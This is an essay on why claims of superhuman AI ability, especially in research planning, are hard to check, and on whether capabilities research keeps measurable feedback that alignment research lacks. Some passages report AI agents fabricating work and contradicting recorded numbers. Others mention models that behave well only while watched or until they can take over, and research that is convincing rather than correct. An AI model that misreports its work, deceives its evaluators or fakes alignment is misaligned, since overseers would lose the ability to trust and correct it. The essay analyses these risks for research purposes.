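# Superhuman AI capabilities that no outcome can readily verify

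## What it takes to check a claim of superhuman ability

An AI system has a superhuman capability if it does a task better than the best human experts. Some claims of superhuman capability are far easier to check than others.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that there was no paper, only a four-page note and source code for Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The code runs to 17 million lines, far more than any referee could read. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification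 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and the proof had passed several independently written checkers. Anyone can repeat the exercise using the instructions in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The fastest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and took under four minutes on 64 processor threads.

Now imagine that the same company announces a ten-year research plan for a branch of biology, written by its model, and claims it is better than any plan the field's leading scientists could write. Unlike software, the plan can't be compiled and tested. Biologists could follow it and see the results in 2036, but they still wouldn't know how the plans they passed over would have turned out. Leading scientists could read the plan today and give an opinion, but the company is claiming that it surpasses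 what those scientists know how to write.

The contrast matters for automated AI research, in which AI systems do a growing part of the work. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it at lower cost. Alignment research aims to make them pursue what their developers and users intend. Claude already writes almost all research code at Anthropic, according to *Alignment is not solved*, an essay by a researcher there. The overall extent of automation is hard to track because the standard American catalogue of job tasks is far too vague for the purpose, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. Someone still has to judge whether the automated work is good. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this is harder for alignment research, because capabilities research mostly aims at things that are easy to measure.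 The objection is that capabilities research may lose this advantage once AI systems pass human level, because further progress would then depend on long-range strategy, forecasts that take a long time to resolve, and research taste, which is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from results. No outcome readily shows whether an AI system is better at these than the best people.

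### Outcomes and opinions

An outcome-based verifier scores an output by what happens in the world or in a computation, without relying on anyone's opinion of its quality. Lean's proof checker and the final result of a chess game are examples. Judgment-based evaluation scores an output by what human or AI raters think of it, as in peer review and literary judging. Developers can train an automatic grader on human opinions so that applying them takes less effort, but the scores still depend on those opinions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys such graders and describes their scores as proxies, which people measure because they cannot measure the thing of interest.

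*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) gives a careful example of judgment-based evaluation. Scientists at US national laboratories each contributed an unpublished direction for follow-up research and the conditions any acceptable paper on it would have to meet. Nine AI agents each wrote 15 papers. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

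The design works because a list of necessary conditions can expose a bad paper, but the list cannot show that a paper is excellent, let alone better than the best a human would write. Unit tests, which are small automatic checks of what a program does, have the same limit. A program that fails one is wrong, but a program that passes them all may still be wrong in some way that nobody tested. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls this one-sided verifiability and builds a training method around it. It is a problem for claims of superhuman ability because the checks that people can easily write tend to be able to refute such a claim but not confirm it.

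Even a Lean proof requires some human judgment, because a person must decide whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a short formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. By the post's count, about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 have code that does not state the paper's main result. Lean has also had a soundness bug, which could let a false proof through. The Riemann proof is well protected against both problems. Its formal statement is only a few lines long in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, where experts had vetted it beforehand, and two of the checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept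 a false proof.

### How far human judgment reaches

People can often recognise work that they could not produce, so evaluation by human judgment is limited by the judge's skill at judging, which may be well above their skill at doing the work. Suppose a judge can tell better research plans from worse ones only up to some level of quality. Above that level, all plans look alike to the judge, or seem to differ only in polish and familiarity. The most the judge can honestly report is that an AI system's plan is as good as any plan they can recognise as good.

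A claim of superhuman ability needs that further step, as well as evidence that the best humans did worse at the same task. For the Riemann proof, that evidence already existed, because mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis for over 150 years. But a person and a model found the proof together, so checking it shows that the proof is correct, not what the model could have done alone.

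Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* uses string theory to show how human ability to evaluate work might reach a limit. A huge team of untrained crowd workers would probably fail to evaluate a new result in the field, even with the task broken into small pieces and AI systems debating the considerations in front of them. Human string theorists might be just as unable to evaluate superhuman string theory. Carlsmith also observes that people judge a piece of work using their beliefs about who produced it. A detective trusts a detailed, consistent alibi partly because few suspects could invent one, and that reason no longer holds if the suspect is a superintelligence. Reviewers of human research similarly assume that their colleagues are honest and make an effort, but they have less reason to assume this of an AI system.

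Judges may also prefer familiar ideas. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports on 6,749 scientists who rated AI-generated research ideas derived from their own papers. They favoured ideas that resembled their own and valued an idea's probability of being true more than its novelty. These ratings are opinions, so they cannot show that the preference was a mistake. But a panel with these preferences would be poorly suited to reward a plan that was good because it departed from what the panel believed.

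An outcome can reveal ability beyond the observer's own because recognizing it does not depend on the observer's skill. A club player who cannot follow a chess engine's moves can still see that the engine won. *Alignment is not solved* compares lacking such an outcome, once people no longer understand what models do, to trying to raise a score on a test that people can neither look at nor fully trust.

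### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from the fact that checking and doing can take very different amounts of work. A sudoku takes long to solve and moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. A new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") takes a second to propose and years to test. People can shift the balance by preparing in advance, for instance by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

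- Objective truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are.
- Speed: a check takes a few seconds.
- Scale: many checks can run at once.
- Low noise: the result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

According to Wei's verifier's law, the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. This happens through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and a reward strengthens whatever led to the good ones. With a reliable check, training can run for many steps and get a clear signal at each one.

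A verifier can turn weak ability into strong performance. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states that with a perfect verifier, the chance of getting at least one correct answer in *k* attempts grows as 1 − e^(−*pk*), where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A model that is right once in a hundred attempts has a 99 percent chance of producing a right answer in 500, and the verifier identifies it. Without the verifier, the attempts are just as likely to include a right answer, but nobody knows which one it is.

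As evidence for the law, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But this evidence is skewed, because Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Few hard-to-verify tasks have therefore been benchmarked, and AI has had little chance to show unexpected ability at them. *Benchmarking Real Work* raises the same sampling problem and concludes that benchmarks overstate what models can do, though its evidence that models do worse under manual grading is anecdotal. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy likewise expects AI to progress faster in mathematics and code, possibly surpassing top experts, than in creative and strategic work.

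The law concerns training, which needs many quick verdicts. Checking whether a claim is true can be done slowly and with far fewer verdicts, as long as they are trustworthy, so objective truth and low noise matter most. A model might also pick up a skill by generalising from other tasks, in which case the skill would be real but hard to demonstrate.

### Four ways an outcome can be missing

An outcome may come late. A forecast about 2036 can be checked definitively in 2036, but by then the system that made it will be long obsolete. Carlsmith makes a similar point about business strategies, in that whether one made money is a good measure, but it takes a long time to find out and there are few cases to learn from.

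An outcome may also be mostly noise, since a company can take excellent advice and still fail. Suppose good advice raises the chance that a decision turns out well from 50 to 55 percent. A conventional statistical test, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, then needs about 780 independent decisions. More outcomes would reduce the effect of noise, but few executives make that many comparable decisions.

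There may be no counterfactual, meaning no record of what would have happened under a different choice. A laboratory that spends five years on one line of research learns what that line yielded, but not what the rejected line would have yielded. Repeating the same line in a hundred more laboratories would not show this either. Someone has to try the alternative, preferably with laboratories assigned to the two lines at random.

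People may also disagree about what counts as success. Two readers can know all the same facts about a novel and still disagree about whether it is good. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* proves that no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate on a task that involves any subjective disagreement about the answer. Such a verifier always gives the same verdict on the same output, so when two informed people disagree about that output, the verdict must contradict one of them.

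The ten-year research plan has all four problems. Its results come late and depend on luck, nobody carries out the rival plans, and scientists disagree about which discoveries are important.

### Kinds of research and kinds of task

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a precise metric improved, such as a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Normal science has no single metric, so researchers ask whether an experiment was informative and whether a hypothesis fits the rest of the data, and they settle disputes with further experiments or mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, neither experiments nor mathematics can settle the question at the time when someone has to evaluate the work, so people rely on thinking and arguing. Einstein's relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough,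 but it does not count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because others could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

Capabilities research has many metrics to improve, but Carlsmith thinks it also needs the taste and interpretation of normal science. Alignment research has some metrics, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks, and a good deal of experimental work. Its conceptual part includes threat models and overall arguments that a system is safe. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that people can evaluate normal science, given humanity's record in fields such as physics and biology. But that record consists of people judging other people's work, and Carlsmith applies it to AI research at the level of top human experts. It is weaker evidence that people can evaluate research above that level.

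Bowkis and colleagues classify tasks as crisp or fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answers. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge, since most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to write down the rule they used.

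Superhuman ability is especially hard to check on hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks where human judgment is systematically wrong and not merely divided. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Asking a larger panel of experts in 1880 would have produced the same wrong answer with more confidence. Averaging many judgments helps when the judges' errors are independent, but correcting an error they share takes evidence from outside the panel.

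Wei's five properties distinguish between tasks that might all be called "fuzzy". A ten-year forecast on a precisely worded question has an answer as objective as that of a proof, and a formula can score the forecaster's stated probability, but only once the ten years have passed. A novel takes a few days to read, but its readers may never agree on how good it is. A machine learning experiment can return results within days, but they don't show whether another design would have taught researchers more. The ratings below are rough and cover the quality of the work, which is harder to establish than whether it contains an error.

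| Task | Objective truth | Speed | Scale | Low noise | Continuous reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | High, once people agree on the statement | High: seconds to minutes | High | High | Low: a proof is valid or it is not |
| Experiment design | Medium: the result is objective, its interpretation less so | Medium: hours to weeks | Medium: every trial costs computing or laboratory time | Medium | Medium |
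| Research direction | Low to medium: experts differ on what matters | Low: years | Low | Low | Low: the rejected directions leave no results to rank |
| Ten-year forecast | High, if the wording is precise | Low: ten years | Medium: many questions can run side by side | Low for one forecast, better for hundreds | High: a formula grades the stated probability |
| Strategy memo | Medium: the goal may be clear, the memo's share in reaching it is not | Low: months to years | Low | Low | Low |
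| Novel | Low | Medium: days of reading | Medium: readers' time sets the limit | Low | Medium: readers can rank novels, but their rankings differ |

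## The view that capabilities research loses its checks too

Capabilities researchers usually test whether a change helped by giving the new model some tasks and counting how many it completes. In the comments on *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Rohin Shah, a research scientist on Google DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, argues that this will get harder as models improve. The post scores ten research areas and concludes that AI will speed up most capabilities research first.

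### Longer tasks and slower tests

Shah describes all capabilities research as trying to get more ability for a given cost or the same ability for less, so researchers usually need to measure ability. They can now do this with tasks that take minutes or hours. Future models will do well on all of those and fail only on tasks that take months, so short tasks will no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. Once a model can handle most week-long tasks, a direct test of the next improvement will take a very long time to give a useful signal. Developers must then either work hard to speed up the test or guide the research with a proxy for ability that is easier to measure.

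A researcher can try 168 successive changes in a week if each test takes an hour, but only one if each test takes a week. Running tests in parallel helps to compare alternatives, but not when each change depends on the result of the previous one. Long tests are also expensive. Under the usual statistical conventions, distinguishing a model that succeeds 50 percent of the time from one that succeeds 55 percent takes about 1,560 independent attempts per model. If each attempt takes a week, each model needs 30 years of running time.

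Shah grants two exceptions. Efficiency research tries to train or run the same model for less, so its abilities stay fixed and nobody has to measure them again. The other exception is pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, because researchers already have a good proxy for progress there. The proxy is perplexity. As a language model reads a passage, it gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If the *N* tokens that actually came next had probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

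(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

A model that gives each token in a text a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as though it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Calculating it requires only text that the model has not seen, and takes no longer for a model that can do month-long tasks.

Perplexity is less useful for checking superhuman ability. It measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote, and that text contains no research plan better than people can write. Falling perplexity is good evidence that a model is becoming more capable in general, but it does not show which abilities have passed the human level.

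Shah expects longer tasks to cause less trouble for alignment research than for capabilities research, because alignment research never had a direct test for one of its central questions. That question is whether a system behaves well because it is aligned or because it is waiting until it has enough power to take over. Nobody could responsibly test this by letting the system gain that power, so alignment researchers already rely on proxies, many of which use short tasks. Shah expects that most areas of capabilities research will increasingly have to solve the same problem of lacking a direct test, but does not claim that capabilities research will stall.

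The argument is weaker if an AI system can finish a week-long task in less than a week. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes in about half of its attempts. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the AI system spends. If a model does a week of expert work in two hours, the test takes two hours. The delay remains when a task includes something a faster model can't speed up, such as a large training run or customers' reactions to a product.

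So far, the practical difficulty has been making the tests. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models could do nearly everything in its expanded set of tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how this made the measurements imprecise. METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR and Epoch AI then developed a set of longer tasks called MirrorCode. On one of them, Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which Epoch believed would take a human engineer weeks. But in a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a METR researcher wrote that models had partly mastered MirrorCode while it was still in development, that it was less representative than hoped, and that long tasks are hard to make even with enough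 money. Rebuilding existing software is convenient for testing because the original program provides the right answers. Most projects that take weeks have no original to check against, so results on the long tasks that are easiest to grade may be poor evidence of how models do on the others.

In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Some of its tasks call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. The staff's opinion could settle whether the designs were useful only because the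 designs were poor.

### Practice needs a signal

Reed (2026) reaches a broader conclusion with a different argument in *The Goodhart Singularity*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed thinks AI systems that automate AI research would be cut off from most of the problems they were supposed to get good at, so they would not become superhuman at everything else soon afterwards, contrary to what many people expect.

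Reed starts from the premise that most things are impossible to get good at without practice. The evidence is that AI abilities are uneven. Models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to being able to practise law. Developers also seem to add skills one at a time. Mechanize, a company that sells practice environments for reinforcement learning, says that one engineer spends a week building each environment to fix one failure seen in a leading model. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, points to the many companies that sell such environments, for skills like using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, and argues that this training would be pointless if models were about to learn as people do. But a developer might pay for Excel practice even if skills transferred fairly well between tasks, because direct practice was quicker.

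Practice also requires a way to determine which attempts were good. Reed believes AI companies lack this for most tasks, but admits that this is partly a guess. For example, they probably have little data on which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. Some people expect better algorithms to compensate by learning more from each example, but Reed replies that no algorithm can learn from examples that don't exist. People have written a lot about most kinds of work but have rarely recorded the steps of doing it. Code is an exception because the text is the work itself.

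Reed's example is the tabletop game Dominion. There is plenty of strategy advice for it online, and Claude can write about it persuasively, but Reed says Claude isn't great at playing it. Claude's training rewarded advice that looks good, whereas a player needs a strategy that wins. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, on chess commentary instead of games.

The Dominion example supports the point about practice but not the claim that the signal is unavailable, because Dominion has fixed rules and a clear winner. A company could run millions of games on its own computers and train a model on the results, which is how AlphaZero learned chess. Reed therefore has to show that simulation would fail for the tasks that matter, and gives two reasons.

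One reason is that automated researchers could not tell whether practice in a simulation had improved the real skill. Even in programming, measured progress can mislead. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of fixes to real software projects, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept. Reed's more speculative reason, drawn from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that what customers want becomes known only when they act on it, so no simulator could contain that information beforehand, however intelligent it is. Reed compares this to Twilight Imperium, a game that takes about twelve hours. Reed prepares for weeks, then finds the plan useless about five minutes in.

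If this is right, feedback on most skills outside programming will come only from using AI throughout the economy, or from AI companies rebuilding parts of the economy. Researchers working only inside a datacenter would raise their models' scores without improving the abilities those scores are meant to measure.

Even wide deployment would provide much better feedback on some tasks than on others. A system that answers a million customer complaints produces a million outcomes to compare. Running a Fortune 500 company or becoming president of the United States, which Reed also mentions, would still produce only a few, noisy outcomes.

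An obvious reply is that a system could be deployed without these skills and learn them quickly on the job. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a fast learner, because they would need a diverse set of real problems to tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one. This argument is less convincing than the rest of the essay, because researchers can hold back some games, programming languages and scientific datasets from training, then count how many attempts a system needs to master each one. They would still have to guess whether a system that learns these quickly would do the same in a business or a war.

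### If skills transfer

Reed's conclusion depends on the assumption that practice on tasks with a good signal does little for tasks without one. Reed concedes that reinforcement learning may generalise better than the essay assumes, but would have expected AI companies to demonstrate it by now. A commenter on the essay objected that generalisation can arrive suddenly. In grokking, a model that has only memorised its training examples begins, after much more training, to answer new ones correctly. The commenter thought that deployment in a few easy industries might provide enough data to cause this.

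A simple model shows how much depends on transfer. Suppose researchers test 100 possible changes to an AI system on checkable tasks and keep the one with the highest score. Each change also affects a skill they can't check. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the two effects, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together. If the two effects are jointly normal, the winning change will be about 2.5 standard deviations better than average on the checkable tasks and, on average, 2.5*ρ* better on the uncheckable skill. With *ρ* at 0.8, that is 2 standard deviations, so the researchers make good progress on a skill they never measured. With *ρ* at 0.1, it is only a quarter of a standard deviation. Reed's argument requires *ρ* to be close to zero, or to fall towards zero as models learn to exploit the tests.

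But researchers can't calculate *ρ* without scores for the uncheckable skill. So even if transfer were good, they couldn't confirm that the model had the skill, or notice if further training on the tests had begun to improve only the test scores. Carlsmith thinks developers may automate hard-to-evaluate work this way, by training models on precise metrics until general abilities carry over.

### Judgment within capabilities research

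Shah and Reed discuss measuring what a finished model can do, while Carlsmith discusses the research that produces the model. Carlsmith, who is not a capabilities researcher, has the impression that this research also needs taste and interpretation. Anyone who evaluates the research, Carlsmith adds, has to evaluate those skills too, including the choice of which experiments to prioritize. In one possible failure, a developer asks an AI system for an overall plan to build more advanced AI and gets one that looks good because it fits the developer's own mistaken beliefs about the technology, and the plan then fails.

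A commenter on *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* made the related criticism that the post assumes capabilities progress needs relatively little taste or creativity. The commenter cited the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, and the OpenAI experiments that scaled it up as a counterexample. These opened up a new range of abilities, but the post considers only improvements to the current kind of model. The post's author agreed that the forecast would matter much less if progress came from a different approach.

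Metrics do reveal some bad judgment, because developers can find out if a plan produces a worse model. But metrics would also improve at a laboratory with mediocre judgment, just more slowly than they could have. Its staff might never notice, because they couldn't compare their progress with what better judgment would have achieved.

### What the view predicts

If Reed is right, benchmark scores should rise faster than performance in real work, especially outside programming. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a large gap of this kind in the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmarks suggest.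 Poor transfer would explain this, but so would vague instructions, or models lacking background knowledge that employees have. OpenAI's models are also already in wide use, so the gap doesn't show what would happen in an isolated datacenter.

METR found that capabilities progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the only measurement METR published was an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results. The public report omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't tell whether skills that benchmarks miss improved at the same pace.

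Reed also expects AI to master industries one at a time, as companies deploy it in each one. Organisations that hold records of real work would gain bargaining power, and AI companies might enter some industries themselves to get the data. Shah's argument implies instead that pretraining and efficiency research would keep their pace while other areas spent more of their effort building tests. The strongest evidence against Reed would be a model that outperformed experienced professionals the first time anyone used it in their field, even though its developer had no data from that field for it to practise on.

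## The view that capabilities research keeps a measurable outcome

Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, grants that "is this a good research idea?" is hard to answer in isolation, but says that a good idea in capabilities research eventually leads to a better benchmark score or a higher profit. Developers would then not need a judge who can recognise superhuman research, because they could try it and measure the results. Griffin wrote the note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and says that little in it is new.

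### Direct feedback and safe feedback

Griffin's argument concerns tasks where someone can try something, observe the outcome and adjust. The most direct way to test a drug is to give it to patients, but patients may die if it fails. An experiment in a petri dish is safe, but a drug that works in the dish may not work in a person. Every field faces this trade-off between directness and safety, and Griffin suspects that it is much worse in alignment research than in capabilities research.

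Suppose a developer wants to train an AI system to make money. The developer could reward it for increasing the value of a virtual trading wallet, where the losses are imaginary. A real wallet would give more direct feedback but put real money at risk. More direct still, the developer could reward the system for raising a company's valuation by any legal means, which carries larger financial and legal risks. The risk grows gradually along this series, so a developer can choose how much to accept. Griffin thinks an irresponsible company might get several bits of feedback even from the last method. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.)

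The same reasoning applies to fuzzy tasks. A document about company culture has no obvious score, but a developer could look at its effect on profit. Griffin claims only that collecting the feedback is not the dangerous part of automating capabilities research, which may still produce a misaligned system.

In alignment research, the direct test would be to give a system real power and see what it does, which Shah ruled out. The obvious safe substitute is to reward research that looks good to human evaluators, but a system might then learn to produce convincing research instead of correct research. Griffin therefore thinks the prospects of automated alignment research depend on finding tasks with feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct.

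Griffin concedes in a footnote that sparse rewards, which come only after a long series of choices, seem to trouble both fields more equally. This concession is large because several of the disputed skills, such as choosing a research direction, produce few outcomes, and those come late. Griffin has shown that capabilities researchers can safely observe an outcome, but they may still learn little from it.

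### Measuring the whole field

Bowkis and colleagues, also at the AI Security Institute, conclude that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research because capabilities research has easily measured targets. Capabilities researchers can train a model, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers have to work from proxies, and deciding what those proxies show about a deployed model is itself a fuzzy task.

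The contrast is less clear for managing research. Bowkis and colleagues count steering research and dividing resources among its directions as a hard-to-supervise task. They have alignment research in mind, but a capabilities laboratory must do this too. Their best reason for expecting such a laboratory to cope is that most fields correct mistakes through repetition. An error missed in one experiment often surfaces in a later one, or when people use the resulting product.

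Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, adds that a model cannot fake high performance. A misaligned model might behave well because it has noticed that it is being watched, but noticing this does not enable it to solve a problem that it otherwise could not. This argument holds only if the test is sound. Lermen's example of a clear metric is a version of SWE-bench, on which the best models' scores rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to over 85 percent by early 2026. Reed's objection that SWE-bench's graders are too lenient applies here too.

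A commenter on Carlsmith's essay extends the argument to the outermost feedback loop, the whole economy. The commenter writes that people can measure capabilities there by AI revenue, and later by the world's production of chips and electricity, but can evaluate alignment only with judgment that may be faulty. Carlsmith largely agrees and thinks it very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research.

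These measures would expose a failure of the whole field. If AI systems spent years on research that looked brilliant but achieved nothing, revenue and production would eventually fall short of what investors had paid for, and people could see this without understanding the research. Reed's worry about automated researchers shut inside a datacenter also has less force here, since revenue comes from customers outside it. But revenue also depends on prices, marketing and competitors, and years would pass before it showed that the research had gone wrong.

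### Scores for ten research areas

The post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to quantify the difference by estimating the order in which AI will make ten areas of AI research ten times faster. The five safety areas are interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment theory, scalable oversight (supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors), AI control (preventing harm from a model that may be misaligned) and tests for dangerous capabilities. The five capabilities areas are pretraining algorithms, post-training methods, data generation, agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and the efficiency of training and running models.

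Each area has a rating from 1 to 10 on each of seven factors, where a higher number means that the factor makes automation easier. The post's author rated the areas after skimming papers and reading AI-written reports on the daily work in each one. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also rated them. The author's ratings make up five eighths of each final rating, and the AI models' ratings make up the rest. Each area's overall score is a weighted average of its seven final ratings.

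The table averages the published ratings over each group of five. The last column shows how much each factor adds to the capabilities areas' lead in the overall score.

| Factor | Weight | Safety areas | Capabilities areas | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
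| Feedback quality | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Labour, not computing, as the bottleneck | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI systems | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Overall score | | 5.21 | 6.45 | +1.24 |

Feedback quality accounts for almost all of the lead. The other six factors nearly cancel out, because capabilities research depends so heavily on computing power that extra labour speeds it up less. If feedback were as poor in the capabilities areas as in the safety areas, the lead would shrink from 1.24 points to 0.06. The forecast therefore depends on whether capabilities researchers will still have good feedback once models are much more capable, which Shah and Reed dispute.

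The ratings cannot settle that dispute. They combine one person's opinions with those of AI models, after about a week of work, and the author warns that the conclusions are sensitive to the weights. They also apply to whole areas. Training efficiency gets 9.12 for feedback because anyone can measure the cost of a training run, but that rating does not measure how easily a manager can tell which of last year's decisions reduced the cost.

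### One revenue figure and fifty decisions

Suppose an AI company makes fifty research decisions in a year, such as which data to discard and which training method to adopt, and knows that together they raised its revenue by $6 billion compared with making the opposite choice each time. A real company couldn't know this, because it never observes the revenue it would have earned from the choices it rejected.

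Each decision might have added $120 million, or one might have added the full $6 billion while the other 49 made no difference. Or 30 might have added $400 million each while the other 20 lost $300 million each. In that last case the company should reverse those 20 decisions, but it can't tell which they are, or even that it made any mistakes.

If *d*₁ is the effect of the first decision, *d*₂ that of the second and so on, the company knows only that

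*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₅₀ = $6 billion.

This is one equation with fifty unknowns. To solve for all of them, the company would need fifty years of annual totals from suitably different combinations of decisions. That assumes the effects simply add up and nothing else moves revenue. If luck also moves revenue, with a standard deviation of about $1 billion a year, then finding a $120 million effect at the usual statistical standards would take about 2,200 annual results, even if the company made every decision by coin toss.

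Knowing only that the year went well reveals very little about which decisions were good. Suppose each of the fifty decisions was equally likely to have raised or lowered revenue by the same amount, independently of the others. Learning that the total effect was positive increases the chance that any particular decision was good from 50 percent to about 56 percent. Griffin's "several bits" of feedback could not identify the good decisions either, because sorting all fifty into good and bad takes fifty bits under these assumptions.

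AlphaZero had the same problem of dividing credit in chess, where dozens of moves lead to one result, but over millions of games good moves turn up more often in the wins. Dividing credit for a company's revenue is difficult mainly because the company cannot repeat the year.

### Rerunning the experiment

Capabilities researchers can often avoid the problem by testing decisions separately. They train a model with and without a change, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. This comparison, called an ablation, shows what would have happened without the change, whereas a manager dividing up credit for revenue has no comparable test.

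Even so, it may not be possible to assign each invention a separate share of the progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran ablations on small language models to measure how much each invention had reduced the computing needed to reach the same performance. Judging by the separate measurements, four changes to the transformer since 2017 should have reduced it by a factor of 3.55, but together they gave a factor of only 1.33. (Another way of reading the training curves gives 2.7.) For all the changes they tested since the LSTM, an older network design, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, while the measured total was 7.9.

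Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine in an otherwise modern car might run worse than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who used this swap to measure the modern engine's contribution would give it too much credit, and would do the same for every other part. The measurements can all be accurate and still not add up to the progress they are supposed to explain.

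The credit also depends on the size of the experiment. The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a higher one. A laboratory that judged the transformer by its smallest experiments would have undervalued it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some inventions may even make small models worse and large models better. A full-scale ablation would reveal such an invention, but someone must first decide that the test is worth the money.

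Badly designed experiments can also mislead researchers. Inventors of new optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training, have often claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives after carefully tuning each one. Many of the claimed gains reflected a poorly tuned AdamW. Adjusting a single setting, the learning rate, could double the training speed of a widely used AdamW baseline. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were up to 1.4 times as fast for small models, but only about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. Rankings could also change during a training run, so researchers who stopped early might choose the wrong optimizer.

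This episode mostly supports Griffin. Researchers had drawn the wrong conclusions from measurable results, but better measurements of the same kind corrected those conclusions, and readers can accept the correction without trusting anyone's taste. The correction still required taste, because someone had to suspect the earlier comparisons and know what a fair one would look like.

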